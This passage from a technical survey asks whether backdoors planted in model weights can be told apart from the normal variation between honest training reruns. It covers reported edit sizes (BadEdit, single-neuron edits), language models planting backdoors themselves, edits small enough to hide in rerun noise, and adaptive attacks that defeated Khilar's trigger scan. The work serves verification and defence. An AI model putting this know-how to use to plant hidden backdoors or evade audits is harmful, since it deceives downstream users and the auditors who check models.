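Here n is the number of test images, and ε_i is the fraction of networks that misclassify image i. An image that every network gets right or every network gets wrong adds nothing to the sum, while an image that half of them get wrong adds the most. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan then estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, where luck would average out, accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

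This result holds for long training, but after only 4 passes through the data, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited images was 0.52 points, so some of the briefly trained networks really were better than others. Training length also changes the effect of a tiny disturbance. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, and after 128 passes the resulting network disagreed with an undisturbed one on 5.14 percent of the test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with entirely different seeds. In short runs, the small change caused 7.0 to 7.5 percent disagreement, and different seeds caused about 8.5 percent.

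Measuring churn directly on honest runs is safer than predicting it from the error rate, although the error rate is easier to measure. By a theorem of Jiang and colleagues (2021), for which Jordan gives a new proof, the expected disagreement between two networks equals their average error rate when the group of networks is well calibrated. This means, for example, that of the images that 30 percent of the networks call a cat, 30 percent really are cats. The small-image classifiers come close to this equality. Summers and Dinneen's networks made errors on about 10 percent of images and disagreed on 10.7 percent. But the ResNet-50 models that Zhuang and colleagues trained on ImageNet made errors on about 23 percent of images and disagreed on only about 15 percent, so they cannot have met the theorem's condition.

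### Where honest runs differ most

Runs can differ more on parts of a test than in their overall scores. Zhuang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of ResNet-18's accuracy on its least stable class was 4 times that of its overall accuracy in a 10-class test and 23 times in a 100-class test. They attribute such instability partly to groups that are rare in the training data. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, for instance, only 0.8 percent of the images showed men with the attribute the network had to detect. The rate at which the network missed the attribute in men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall miss rate.

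Some of this extra variation comes from averaging over fewer images. If errors are independent and all classes are equally difficult, the standard deviation for each class is about 3 times that for the whole test when there are 10 equal classes, and 10 times when there are 100. The measured maximum for the 10-class test is therefore not much more than chance would produce. A verifier who searches many small groups for signs of an edit will find large differences between honest models too.

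Honest runs can differ more in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated the standard deviation of their accuracy, excluding variation due to the limited test sample. It was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of similar objects. Backdoor triggers are often features that rarely appear in normal data. If honest models also vary more on inputs with such features, a strange answer to such an input is weaker evidence of tampering than a strange answer to an ordinary one.

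Fine-tuning can be another exception. Jordan fine-tuned the language models BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for BERT-Large. Rerunning BERT-Large could produce a model that was really better or worse, whereas most of the variation in BERT-Base's measured accuracy came from the limited size of the test set.

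*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a similar problem in fine-tuning. Its runs differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of some added weights. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points in either direction from the choice of questions. The variation between training runs was about twice as large. The researchers had previously reported differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from this noise.

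### Language models trained from scratch

Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a small language model as in image classifiers. They trained it 100 times with different starting weights and compared the resulting models' predictions on a standard collection of text. On average, two of the models disagreed on 17.3 percent of predictions. Across all the runs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of only 0.20 around a typical value of about 75.

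In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of BERT-Base, a much more widely used model, and released 25 finished models with different starting weights and data orders. They also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, bringing the total to 165 checkpoints. One run took about four and a half days on 16 TPU chips.

The researchers fine-tuned each model five times on every task of a standard language-understanding benchmark and averaged the results. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 reproductions. But it beat all 25 at recognizing when two questions mean the same thing, and it did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage.

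Sellam and colleagues consider both randomness and their changed setup possible causes of these discrepancies. The original training dataset was unavailable, so they used a more recent version, and they also changed some settings. The discrepancies therefore do not prove that randomness alone could move BERT outside the range. A verifier with an incomplete training recipe would have the same problem, since a score outside the honest range could come from tampering or from an innocent difference in the data.

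The Pythia models were released with their data and recipe, which allows a cleaner comparison. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and compares benchmark performance, internal representations and how the weights developed during training. Training was largely stable across seeds, but the fifty runs included some outliers. If a verifier's only reproduction is an outlier, an honest release could look suspicious.

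Other recent experiments give a sense of the spread in individual measures:

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs for each source of randomness, using a model with 300 million weights. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did.
- *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of preparing web text by training a model with 400 million weights five times on each. A benchmark score called Core averaged 0.154 for one and 0.142 for the other, with standard deviations of just under 0.004. The lowest score from the better dataset was still above the highest from the other.
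- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds for each training method. With ordinary training, the average over several tasks ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, but scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. The apparent effect of the new method on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed.

As with image classifiers, one source of randomness causes nearly as much variation in loss as two. The ReScraper result is more encouraging for a verifier, because it shows that changing the training data can move a score beyond the spread among honest runs. However, the two datasets differed throughout, whereas a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

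Benchmark accuracy can still vary greatly between runs of larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports this across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, were relatively stable. A verifier therefore cannot assume that every benchmark is equally repeatable. These results do not contradict the stability found for Pythia, since the two projects used different models and measures.

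Evidence from repeated training becomes scarce at about this model size. ReScraper's developers measured seed variation only on their smallest model because of the cost, and they describe this as common practice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated training as too expensive for large language models and proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. That variation may help researchers judge how noisy a benchmark is, but it cannot show how far apart the weights of separate runs would end up, because the checkpoints share nearly all of their training.

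The three identically configured language-model runs described earlier provide evidence for models of up to one billion weights, and the eight-seed benchmark study covers models of up to 1.3 billion. The model that the education start-up in Srivastava and colleagues' example wants to adapt has 70 billion, more than fifty times as many. It is an open question whether honest runs at that size differ by more or less, relative to the size of the model.

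## The view that finished models vary too much for an edit to show

A developer could train a model as declared, plant a backdoor in the finished weights and release the result. A verifier who retrained the model from scratch would find a large distance between the two sets of weights. The distance would have been almost the same without the backdoor, so it cannot show whether the developer was honest. On this view, comparing finished weights cannot expose a planted edit, however carefully the verifier follows the recipe.

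Srivastava and colleagues base their argument on hardware differences. They trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and in both cases the weights from different types of GPU kept moving apart as training went on. Auditors therefore cannot simply compare their own final weights with the trainer's. Comparing the models' answers does not solve the problem, because honestly trained models also differ in their answers.

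Donaghy and colleagues argue that even someone with the full training recipe of an open-source model cannot tell whether the developer followed it, because an honest reproduction will not match the released weights. A check that accepts an approximate match could miss a backdoor, since a few poisoned documents are enough to create one. They conclude that even open-source models are not fully verifiable unless their developers train them with bitwise reproducible arithmetic.

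However, even a small number of documents can change the weights substantially. Training amplifies their effect as it would amplify a rounding error, so the poisoned model should end up about as far from the reproduction as an honest one would. The view that an edit won't show therefore holds for most edits made during a long run from random weights, because the distance has already reached its ceiling. Nothing amplifies an edit made after training, so whether it shows depends on how large it has to be to work.

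### Edits measured against the size of the model

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, added backdoors to trained networks while limiting how far any single weight could move. They then measured the whole edit relative to the model:

relative change = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

The table shows some of their results for image classifiers and for two networks that classify sentences as subjective or objective. W denotes the original weights and W′ the edited ones. The norm ‖W‖ is the straight-line distance of the weights from zero, so a relative change of 0.01 means the edit's size is 1 percent of the norm. Success is the share of inputs containing the trigger that received the attacker's chosen answer.

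| Network | Limit per weight | Change (% of norm) | Backdoor success (%) | Normal accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 18.11 | 91.48 → 86.82 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 4.20 | 90.62 | 91.48 → 87.27 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 6.88 | 99.78 | 91.48 → 89.76 |
| ResNet-20 | none | 9.14 | 99.98 | 91.48 → 90.21 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 5.65 | 99.92 | 93.27 → 91.95 |
| ResNet-56 | none | 13.02 | 99.99 | 93.27 → 92.89 |
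| Text, convolutional | 0.01 | 0.47 | 100 | 88.01 → 88.49 |
| Text, recurrent | 0.01 | 2.32 | 97.98 | 86.06 → 86.26 |

The image classifiers needed edits of roughly 4 to 7 percent of the norm before the backdoor worked reliably. At 1.76 percent, the backdoor did little better than guessing, which succeeds 10 percent of the time with ten classes. The text classifiers needed smaller edits. Garg and colleagues suggest this is because those classifiers had only two classes, so the backdoor had fewer kinds of input to redirect.

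In the image classifiers, the smallest edits reduced normal accuracy the most. Under a tight limit on the size of the edit, adding the backdoor worsened performance on everything else, and accuracy recovered as the limit loosened. This makes it harder to hide an edit by keeping it small. In Jordan's experiment with 60,000 runs, the accuracy of a small image classifier had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, whereas ResNet-20 lost between 1.3 and 4.7 points after editing. Even if the weights revealed nothing, a verifier with a few honest reproductions would probably notice that the released model was less accurate than it should be. But the unrestricted edit of ResNet-56 lowered accuracy by only 0.38 points, and the two text classifiers in the table became slightly more accurate, so accuracy does not reliably reveal an edit either.

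Garg and colleagues considered a different way to hide an edit, in the rounding that occurs when someone stores a model at lower precision. In their example, a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ changes by about 33 percent when it moves from a 16-bit to an 8-bit device. Because the weight is so small, even that change contributes almost nothing to the norm. Conversion to a given format also follows a fixed rule, so a verifier who has the original file can repeat it exactly. Divergence between training runs hides an edit much better because it is harder to repeat.

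### Edits to a few layers or a few weights

Researchers have developed ways of correcting single facts in a language model without retraining it. One of them, rank-one editing, changes a single weight matrix, the grid of numbers that a layer multiplies its input by:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are two lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the grid of all their pairwise products. The edit can change every weight in the matrix, but u and v describe it completely. In a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, 5,000 numbers determine the changes to 4 million weights. Such an edit can replace one stored association, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without changing other facts.

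A backdoor has to respond to its trigger in any surrounding text, so editing a single association is not enough. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted this kind of editing to plant backdoors in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older language models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. The edits changed three neighbouring layers in each model. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, the backdoor succeeded every time and normal accuracy changed by at most 0.11 points. On an unrelated question-answering test, the share of exact answers fell by only 0.2 points for GPT2-XL and 0.1 for GPT-J. After later fine-tuning on the full set of clean training data, the backdoors still succeeded 85 to 100 percent of the time on two classification tasks.

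By late 2026, language models could make such edits themselves. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of other networks and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The models could not run these networks or compute their gradients. All five succeeded on a small classifier of handwritten digits, one by changing only six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a larger image classifier and on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, used here to sort news articles.

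The next table compares these edits with backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted by fine-tuning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and then merges them into the model. In every row, the backdoor succeeded on all the triggered test inputs.

| Model and edit | Source | Weights changed | Normal accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, three layers | Li and colleagues | 31 million (2.1%) | 57.80 → 57.80 |
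| GPT-J, three layers | Li and colleagues | 200 million (3.3%) | 64.22 → 64.33 |
| Qwen, direct edit after full fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79 → 94.50 |
| Qwen, direct edit after LoRA | Wang and colleagues | 564,740 (0.11%) | 95.35 → 95.16 |
| Qwen, poisoned full fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues | 493 million (99.84%) | 94.79 → 94.02 |
| Qwen, poisoned LoRA | Wang and colleagues | 478 million (96.66%) | 95.35 → 94.86 |

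The drop of 0.29 points after the smallest Qwen edit amounts to 22 articles out of 7,600, and unedited runs can easily differ by that much.

The smallest edit relative to its model, reported in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), changed a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B, or 6,144 weights, which is 0.0005 percent of the model. It came from a study in which a version of DeepSeek planted backdoors in three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, in 18 separate sessions. On average the backdoor succeeded on 99.2 percent of triggered reviews of the kind used for the editing and on 97.6 percent of those from another field. In 17 of the 18 sessions DeepSeek settled on the final layer without being told where to edit.

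Liu and colleagues also explain why ordinary tests missed these edits. The edited models' average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores. Some edits made a model misclassify more positive reviews as negative but correctly recognize more negative ones. These changes partly cancelled out, so they were hard to see in overall accuracy.

### Why fine-tuned backdoors stay close to the original

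The number of changed weights is a poor measure of an edit's size. Poisoned LoRA training altered almost every weight in Qwen, but perhaps each by very little, while a direct edit may change a few weights a lot. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* that fine-tuning a clean model to add a backdoor nearly always produces weights close to the clean ones, in the same basin of the loss. A backdoored model trained from scratch tends to end up in a different basin.

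Their analysis also gives an approximate upper limit on the size of the change:

size of edit ≤ ΔL / (‖g‖ · cos θ)

ΔL is the amount by which the loss on triggered inputs must fall for the backdoor to work, and g is the gradient of that loss. θ is the angle between this gradient and the direction of the best compromise, which lowers the loss on triggered inputs without raising the normal loss much. If g is large and θ is small, a small change to the weights is enough. This is plausible for a trigger that hardly ever occurs in normal data, since few normal answers depend on how the model responds to it.

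If an edited model shares a basin with its unedited version, a similar loss barrier will separate each of them from a reproduction in another basin, so measuring that barrier will not reveal the edit.

An edit does change some individual answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 image classifier with 640 images to insert a backdoor, which worked 97.63 percent of the time. Normal accuracy fell from 94.72 to 93.58 percent. The correlation between the original and edited models' right and wrong answers was 0.697, which implies that about 3.4 percent of the test images switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Two unedited runs of Jordan's classifier, which was about as accurate, disagreed on roughly 5 percent of images. The edit thus changed fewer answers than a rerun would, and a verifier who never sees the unedited model cannot separate the edit's effect from run-to-run variation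 by counting disagreements.

### A worked example

To judge how much an edit would add to the distance between a released model and its reproduction, we first need the distance when there is no edit. Suppose that the weights of two independently trained models, treated as arrows from zero, each have length 1 and are at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the models are √2, or about 1.41, apart. In the ResNet-20 experiment of Jia and colleagues, the distance between a full rerun and the original was 0.955 times the distance between independent models. At that ratio, the verifier's reproduction would be D = 0.955 × 1.41 ≈ 1.35 from an honest release.

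Now suppose that the developer adds an edit of size e in a direction unrelated to the difference between the two models. The edit is at right angles to that difference, so the squares of the two lengths add (they combine in quadrature):

D′ = √(D² + e²) ≈ D · (1 + e²/2D²)

An edit of 1 percent of the norm increases the distance by about 0.003 percent, since e²/2D² is 0.0001 / 3.65, or about 0.00003. The figure of 0.955 for honest runs is uncertain by ±0.004, or about 0.4 percent, which is roughly 150 times the increase from the edit.

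The effect grows with the square of the edit's size, so an edit only about 12 times larger would match that spread. Setting e²/2D² equal to 0.0042 gives e ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent of the norm.

Even then, the verifier would usually miss the edit. Suppose the distances for honestly trained models follow a bell curve with this spread, and the verifier rejects any model whose distance is more than two standard deviations above the average. About 2 percent of honestly trained models would fail. An edit of 12 percent of the norm shifts the distance by one standard deviation, so the verifier would miss it about 84 percent of the time. The edit would have to be about 17.5 percent of the norm for the verifier to have an even chance of detecting it.

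### How well the assumptions hold

Real networks are not quite orthogonal. Jia and colleagues measured an average cosine distance of 0.83 between independent ResNet-20 models, where 1 means a right angle and 0 means the same direction. If their norms are equal, such models lie √(2 × 0.83) ≈ 1.29 times their norm apart, instead of 1.41. The rerun then misses by about 1.23, and the edit that matches the honest spread shrinks from 12 to 11 percent of the norm.

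The assumption of equal norms can also be tested. If the norms are equal, the ratio of reproduction error to reference distance should be the square root of the same ratio measured by cosine distance. For ResNet-20, the predicted ratio is 0.956 (the square root of 0.914) and the measured ratio was 0.955. For ResNet-50, the predicted ratio is 0.62 and the measured ratio was 0.815, so the example does not apply to that network without new measurements.

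The direction of the edit matters more. If an edit of 1 percent pointed straight along the line between the two models, it would change the distance by about 0.7 percent, which is more than the spread among honest runs. Such an alignment is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.002. An edit with that alignment would change the distance by another 0.001 percent or so, up or down. Edits made by training are not random, and they might line up better with the ways honest runs differ. The published sizes of edits give only their length, so they cannot show whether this happens.

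The example also uses ±0.004 as the spread among individual reruns. If it is instead the uncertainty of an average over several reruns, the distances from individual reruns vary more, and even larger edits would fit inside the tolerance.

Where a direct comparison is possible, actual edits support the example. Garg and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-20 networks trained on the same photographs that Jia and colleagues used. Their edits of 6.88 and 9.14 percent would raise the distance by about 0.13 and 0.23 percent, a third to a half of the spread among honest reruns. The unrestricted edit of ResNet-56, at 13 percent, might be just large enough to stand out if that network's reruns varied by a similar amount. But an edit less than half that size gave ResNet-56 an almost equally reliable backdoor.

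For the language models, the number of changed weights allows only a rough estimate. If an edit changes a fraction f of the weights, each by r times the typical size of a weight, its relative size is

relative change ≈ r · √f

If each changed weight moved by the size of a typical weight (r = 1), the smallest Qwen edit would be about 1.5 percent of the norm and the single-neuron edit of Llama about 0.2 percent. To reach 12 percent, the changed weights would have to move by about 8 times the typical weight in Qwen and more than 50 times in Llama. The edits to GPT2-XL changed far more weights and would reach 12 percent if each moved by about 0.8 of the typical weight. That would almost completely rewrite the edited matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the unchanged accuracy. However, the 12 percent comes from a small image classifier, and the figure for these language models could be quite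 different.

### When reruns stay close together

Reruns can end much closer together than in the example, where they are nearly as far apart as unrelated models. In a comparison that Srivastava and colleagues made for another purpose, models trained on different GPU types, with everything else held fixed, ended only 1.1 units apart on average (standard deviation 0.07), while models trained with different data orders ended 133.2 units apart. The rerun error was thus less than 1 percent of the distance caused by a new data order, compared with 95.5 percent of the reference distance in the ResNet-20 experiment.

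The same calculation now shows that the verifier would easily notice an edit of 1 percent. If the models with different data orders had equal norms and were no more than a right angle apart, each norm was at least 133.2/√2, or about 94 units. A 1 percent edit would then be at least 0.94 units long and would raise the distance from 1.1 to at least 1.45, an increase of five standard deviations. Even an edit of 0.4 units would raise the distance by one standard deviation.

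Srivastava and colleagues do not say whether these figures come from training the image classifier or fine-tuning GPT-2. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for one pass through a small body of text gives rounding differences much less time to grow than training a network from random weights. If the figures come from fine-tuning, they fit the earlier evidence that most of the sensitivity lies at the start of training. In that case, the education start-up in Srivastava and colleagues' example, which pays for fine-tuning, would have a better chance of catching an edit than someone checking a model trained from scratch, provided it had the trainer's seed, data order and software settings.

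The claim that finished models vary too much for an edit to show is therefore true of only some training runs, depending on how far honest reruns diverge by the end of training. A verifier can measure that divergence before deciding whether comparing the finished models is worthwhile.

### What a single distance leaves out

Critics of this view can accept all the arithmetic and object to the choice of statistic. Total distance is a very crude summary of the difference between two models. It is computed from the sum of the squared differences in all the weights, which discards where the differences are and whether they form a pattern. An edit to one neuron can therefore have the same total distance as a faint change spread over the entire network. A rank-one edit has a highly regular structure, and nothing in the example shows that divergence between honest runs would have a similar one.

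Proving that no comparison of finished models can work would require an argument that covers every test a verifier could run. Goldwasser et al. proved a result of that kind for certain simple networks with rigged random numbers, under cryptographic assumptions. Srivastava et al. and Donaghy et al. argue that an honest mismatch and a dishonest one can look alike, which is enough to rule out a simple comparison of weights or hashes. They offer no proof that every test would fail for ordinary edits to ordinary models.

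Even measuring only the edited layer may not reveal the edit. Suppose an edit of 1 percent of the model's norm is confined to one layer, which accounts for a twenty-fifth of the model's squared norm. The edit is then 5 percent of that layer's norm and raises the distance between runs in that layer by about 0.07 percent. This is 25 times the effect on the whole model, but only a sixth of the spread among honest runs, even if a single layer varies no more between runs than the whole network does. To find such an edit among fully separated runs, a verifier has to use more than its location and length.

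## The view that edits leave patterns that honest variation does not

Supporters of this view think a verifier can detect an edit by the regular pattern it leaves in the weights, even when the edit barely changes the total distance between the released model and its reproduction. They don't expect honest divergence to form the same pattern, because it builds up over thousands of steps and reaches nearly every weight.

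### Measuring along one direction

Suppose the verifier already knows what edit to look for. Every edit has a direction, which describes how much each weight moves relative to the others. We can write it as a list of numbers u, scaled to have length 1. The verifier subtracts the reproduction's weights R from the released weights W′ and measures how far the difference extends along u:

s = u · (W′ − R)

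The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. An edit of size e along u adds e to s, while honest divergence adds only the part that lies along u.

In the earlier ResNet-20 example, the honest difference was 1.35 times the model's norm. If it is spread evenly over 270,000 weights, every direction gets an equal share of its squared length. The typical component in any one direction is then

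1.35 / √270,000 ≈ 0.0026

of the norm. An edit of 1 percent is 0.01 of the norm, so it stands out almost fourfold.

If honest values of s follow a bell curve, a verifier who rejects any model whose s is more than two standard deviations above zero will reject about 2 percent of honest models and miss the edit about 3 percent of the time. With the same rate of false alarms, a verifier using the total distance missed an edit 12 times as large 84 percent of the time. The test would be more sensitive for larger networks, because the same noise would be spread over more directions. With 1.6 billion weights, the 1 percent edit would stand out about 300-fold.

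### When the verifier does not know the direction

A real verifier does not know u and has to try many directions, and each one increases the chance of mistaking honest noise for an edit. Among 50,000 independent honest readings, the largest is typically a little over four standard deviations, which is more than the 1 percent edit produces. A 1.5 percent edit produces nearly six, so it would still be detectable. But a verifier who considers every possible direction cannot distinguish edits from honest variation, because one of those directions is the straight line between two honest models, along which they differ by the full 1.35 norms.

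Knowing the type of edit narrows the search. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size, by a calculation called singular value decomposition. Noise that is spread evenly over a matrix has no large pieces. According to a standard result about random matrices, if such noise has total size N in a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, its largest piece has a size of about

N · (1/√1,000 + 1/√4,000) ≈ 0.047 N

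If honest runs differ by 1.35 times the matrix's norm, the largest piece of their difference is about 6.4 percent of that norm. Suppose the earlier edit, at 5 percent of its layer's norm, is a rank-one edit to a single matrix. The same theory predicts that it raises the largest piece to about 7.2 percent. Evenly spread noise would almost never reach that value by chance, so the verifier could find the edit without knowing its direction. An edit below about 3 percent of the matrix's norm would leave the largest piece almost unchanged.

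These calculations assume that noise is equal in all directions, but real training noise is larger in some than in others. Suppose that half of its squared length lay in just 100 directions. The typical component along each would be almost 0.1 norms, so a 1 percent edit in one of those directions would be only a tenth of a standard deviation. The remaining directions would have less noise than before, and an edit there would stand out more than fivefold.

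Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how uneven such changes can be in small language models. Khilar took two unrelated, clean fine-tuned versions of the same model and calculated how strongly the weight changes in each acted on every token in the vocabulary. The two sets of scores had a correlation of +0.78, so a verifier who searched for the most affected tokens would mostly find those that any fine-tuning affects. The verifier needs several honest models for comparison to know what is unusual.

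### Testing whether two models share a basin

The loss barrier gives information that distance does not, because it depends on the networks that lie between two models. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They then measured error rate, instead of loss, at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two trained networks. The barrier was the largest rise above the average error rate of the two ends. If it was below 2 percentage points, they counted the networks as linearly connected.

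When the copies separated at the very start, only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, passed this test. For the others, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20's error rate was about 8 percent at each end, and guessing among ten classes gives 90 percent error, so the barrier was about 82 percentage points.

Copies that separated later ended in the same basin. The split had to come at least 1.5 percent of the way through training for VGG-16, 3 percent for ResNet-20, 16 percent for Inception-v3 and 20 percent for ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues also tested whether late copies ended in the same basin only because they had less training left. They gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers hardly changed.

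As in the spawn-and-perturb experiment, the neurons may need reordering before the test, a step called permutation alignment. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, too many to try. Weight matching reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. Neither method is certain to find the best order, so the barrier measured after alignment is an upper limit on the barrier under the best order.

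*The Butterfly Effect* reviews earlier work showing that alignment can connect networks with different random starting weights. In the paper's own tests, alignment did not help with identical copies, so it will probably not make an honest reproduction match if the verifier uses the developer's starting weights. Alignment is still worth doing, because without it a developer who only reordered the neurons would seem to have changed the whole model.

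### When the barrier helps

A tampered model can have a lower barrier than an honest one. Suppose a verifier compares each of two models with the original classifier. The first is a copy of the original that someone has fine-tuned to add a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that such a model nearly always stays in the original's basin, so its barrier is close to zero. The second is an honest reproduction trained from scratch, which may have landed in another basin, with a barrier of 80 points. A verifier who took a low barrier as a sign of honesty would accept the backdoored copy and reject the honest reproduction.

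The test is more useful if the verifier restarts training from a late checkpoint, after the network has settled into a basin. An honest rerun should then have a low barrier to the released model. A high barrier would suggest that the released model came from a different run, perhaps one trained from scratch on poisoned data, but a low barrier would not rule out a backdoor that the developer added by fine-tuning. The verifier must also trust or separately check all training before the checkpoint, which for ResNet-50 is the first fifth, because the rerun inherits any earlier edit.

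A late restart also makes it easier to detect an edit by measuring along a known direction, because honest runs have less time to diverge. If they ended only a tenth as far apart, a 0.1 percent edit in that direction would be as easy to detect as the 1 percent edit was before.

Image classifiers generally stay in one basin during fine-tuning, according to earlier work cited in *The Butterfly Effect*, but language models may not. The paper also cites Juneja and colleagues (2023), who found that training noise can send fine-tuned language models into different basins. A high barrier between two language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights could therefore come from training noise rather than a deliberate edit.

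### Reading a trigger from the weights

Detection is easier when the verifier has the parent model, the version the suspect was made from. Subtracting the parent's weights removes all the divergence that built up before the two separated. In Khilar's experiments, clean fine-tuning changed the scanned layers by 0.06 to 0.11 percent of their norm. The divergence in the ResNet-20 example is more than a thousand times as large, relative to the model.

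Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself. If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a particular word, the layers that read this word should have changed unusually strongly in how they process it. The method takes the difference ΔW between the suspect and a clean reference model and calculates a score for every token k:

score(k) = the average size of ΔW · x(k)

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer, and the average is over the matrices in that layer that take it as input. Khilar measures x(k) on the trusted parent model, so the auditor never has to run the suspect model.

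As the correlation of +0.78 suggests, this score alone is a poor guide. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (score(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

The method reports the token with the highest z in any scanned layer, after excluding punctuation and very short fragments. It needs the parent model, about five clean fine-tuned models and one more as a reference. In a test on three models, it found the trigger in all three with the clean comparison and in none without it.

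The test models learned to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore wrong answers suggested by the user. When the trigger phrase appeared, the backdoored models agreed with the wrong suggestion. The training data also contained similar phrases with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting special phrases. Khilar finalized the method in writing before running these tests. For all 14 ordinary backdoors (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium), the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger phrase. The GPT-2 phrases had already influenced which layers the method scans, so only the eight SmolLM2 models test the complete method on new triggers.

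The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. At first, this test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. The initial false alarms are a warning for verifiers because an innocent difference in training was enough to cause them.

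Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. It found none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it reads and made those layers look normal. It also missed the trigger in all eight models that the attacker had trained to keep the score low. The backdoors in these models still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy did not fall. The trigger ranked first somewhere in each of these models, but another token scored higher elsewhere. The method might find these triggers if it reported several candidates, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

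The method finds a trace of the training, which is not necessarily the part of the network that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97 percent of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. The training in these experiments also left a lot to find, since the trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of the examples. In the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, 0.00016 percent of the tokens was enough to implant a backdoor. None of Khilar's main tests used a model with more than about half a billion weights.

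### Detecting backdoors in adapters

Developers who fine-tune with LoRA often publish the added weights separately, as an adapter. The adapter is the difference from the parent model, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract the parent's weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each adapter in 20 numbers, five for each of four matrices in one late layer. Two of the five measure the size of the whole change and of its largest rank-one piece. The other three describe the change's shape, such as how much of it is concentrated in that piece.

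The measures of shape distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones better than overall size did. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each measure by how often it correctly ranked a random poisoned adapter against a random clean one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Overall size scored 57 to 61 percent, depending on the model family, while the measures of shape scored 75 to 98 percent. A classifier that combined all 20 numbers made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters in each of three families. But it first needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples from each family, and the attackers in the test did not try to evade it.

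Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found nearly the opposite for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The best measure was how much the size of the change varied across the network's matrices, which perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones. Several measures of concentration did little better than guessing. The results may differ because Lelle combined measurements from all layers, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a single late layer after finding that early layers separated the two groups much less well.

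Lelle's measure failed on a larger model. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, poisoning shifted the measure by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters. In the model with 7 billion weights, the shift was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the choice of random seed mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. The best of the 19 measures Lelle tried caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters when the threshold was set high enough that it flagged none of the 4 clean ones. A verifier who retrains with the declared seed might remove much of this noise, but Lelle did not test that.

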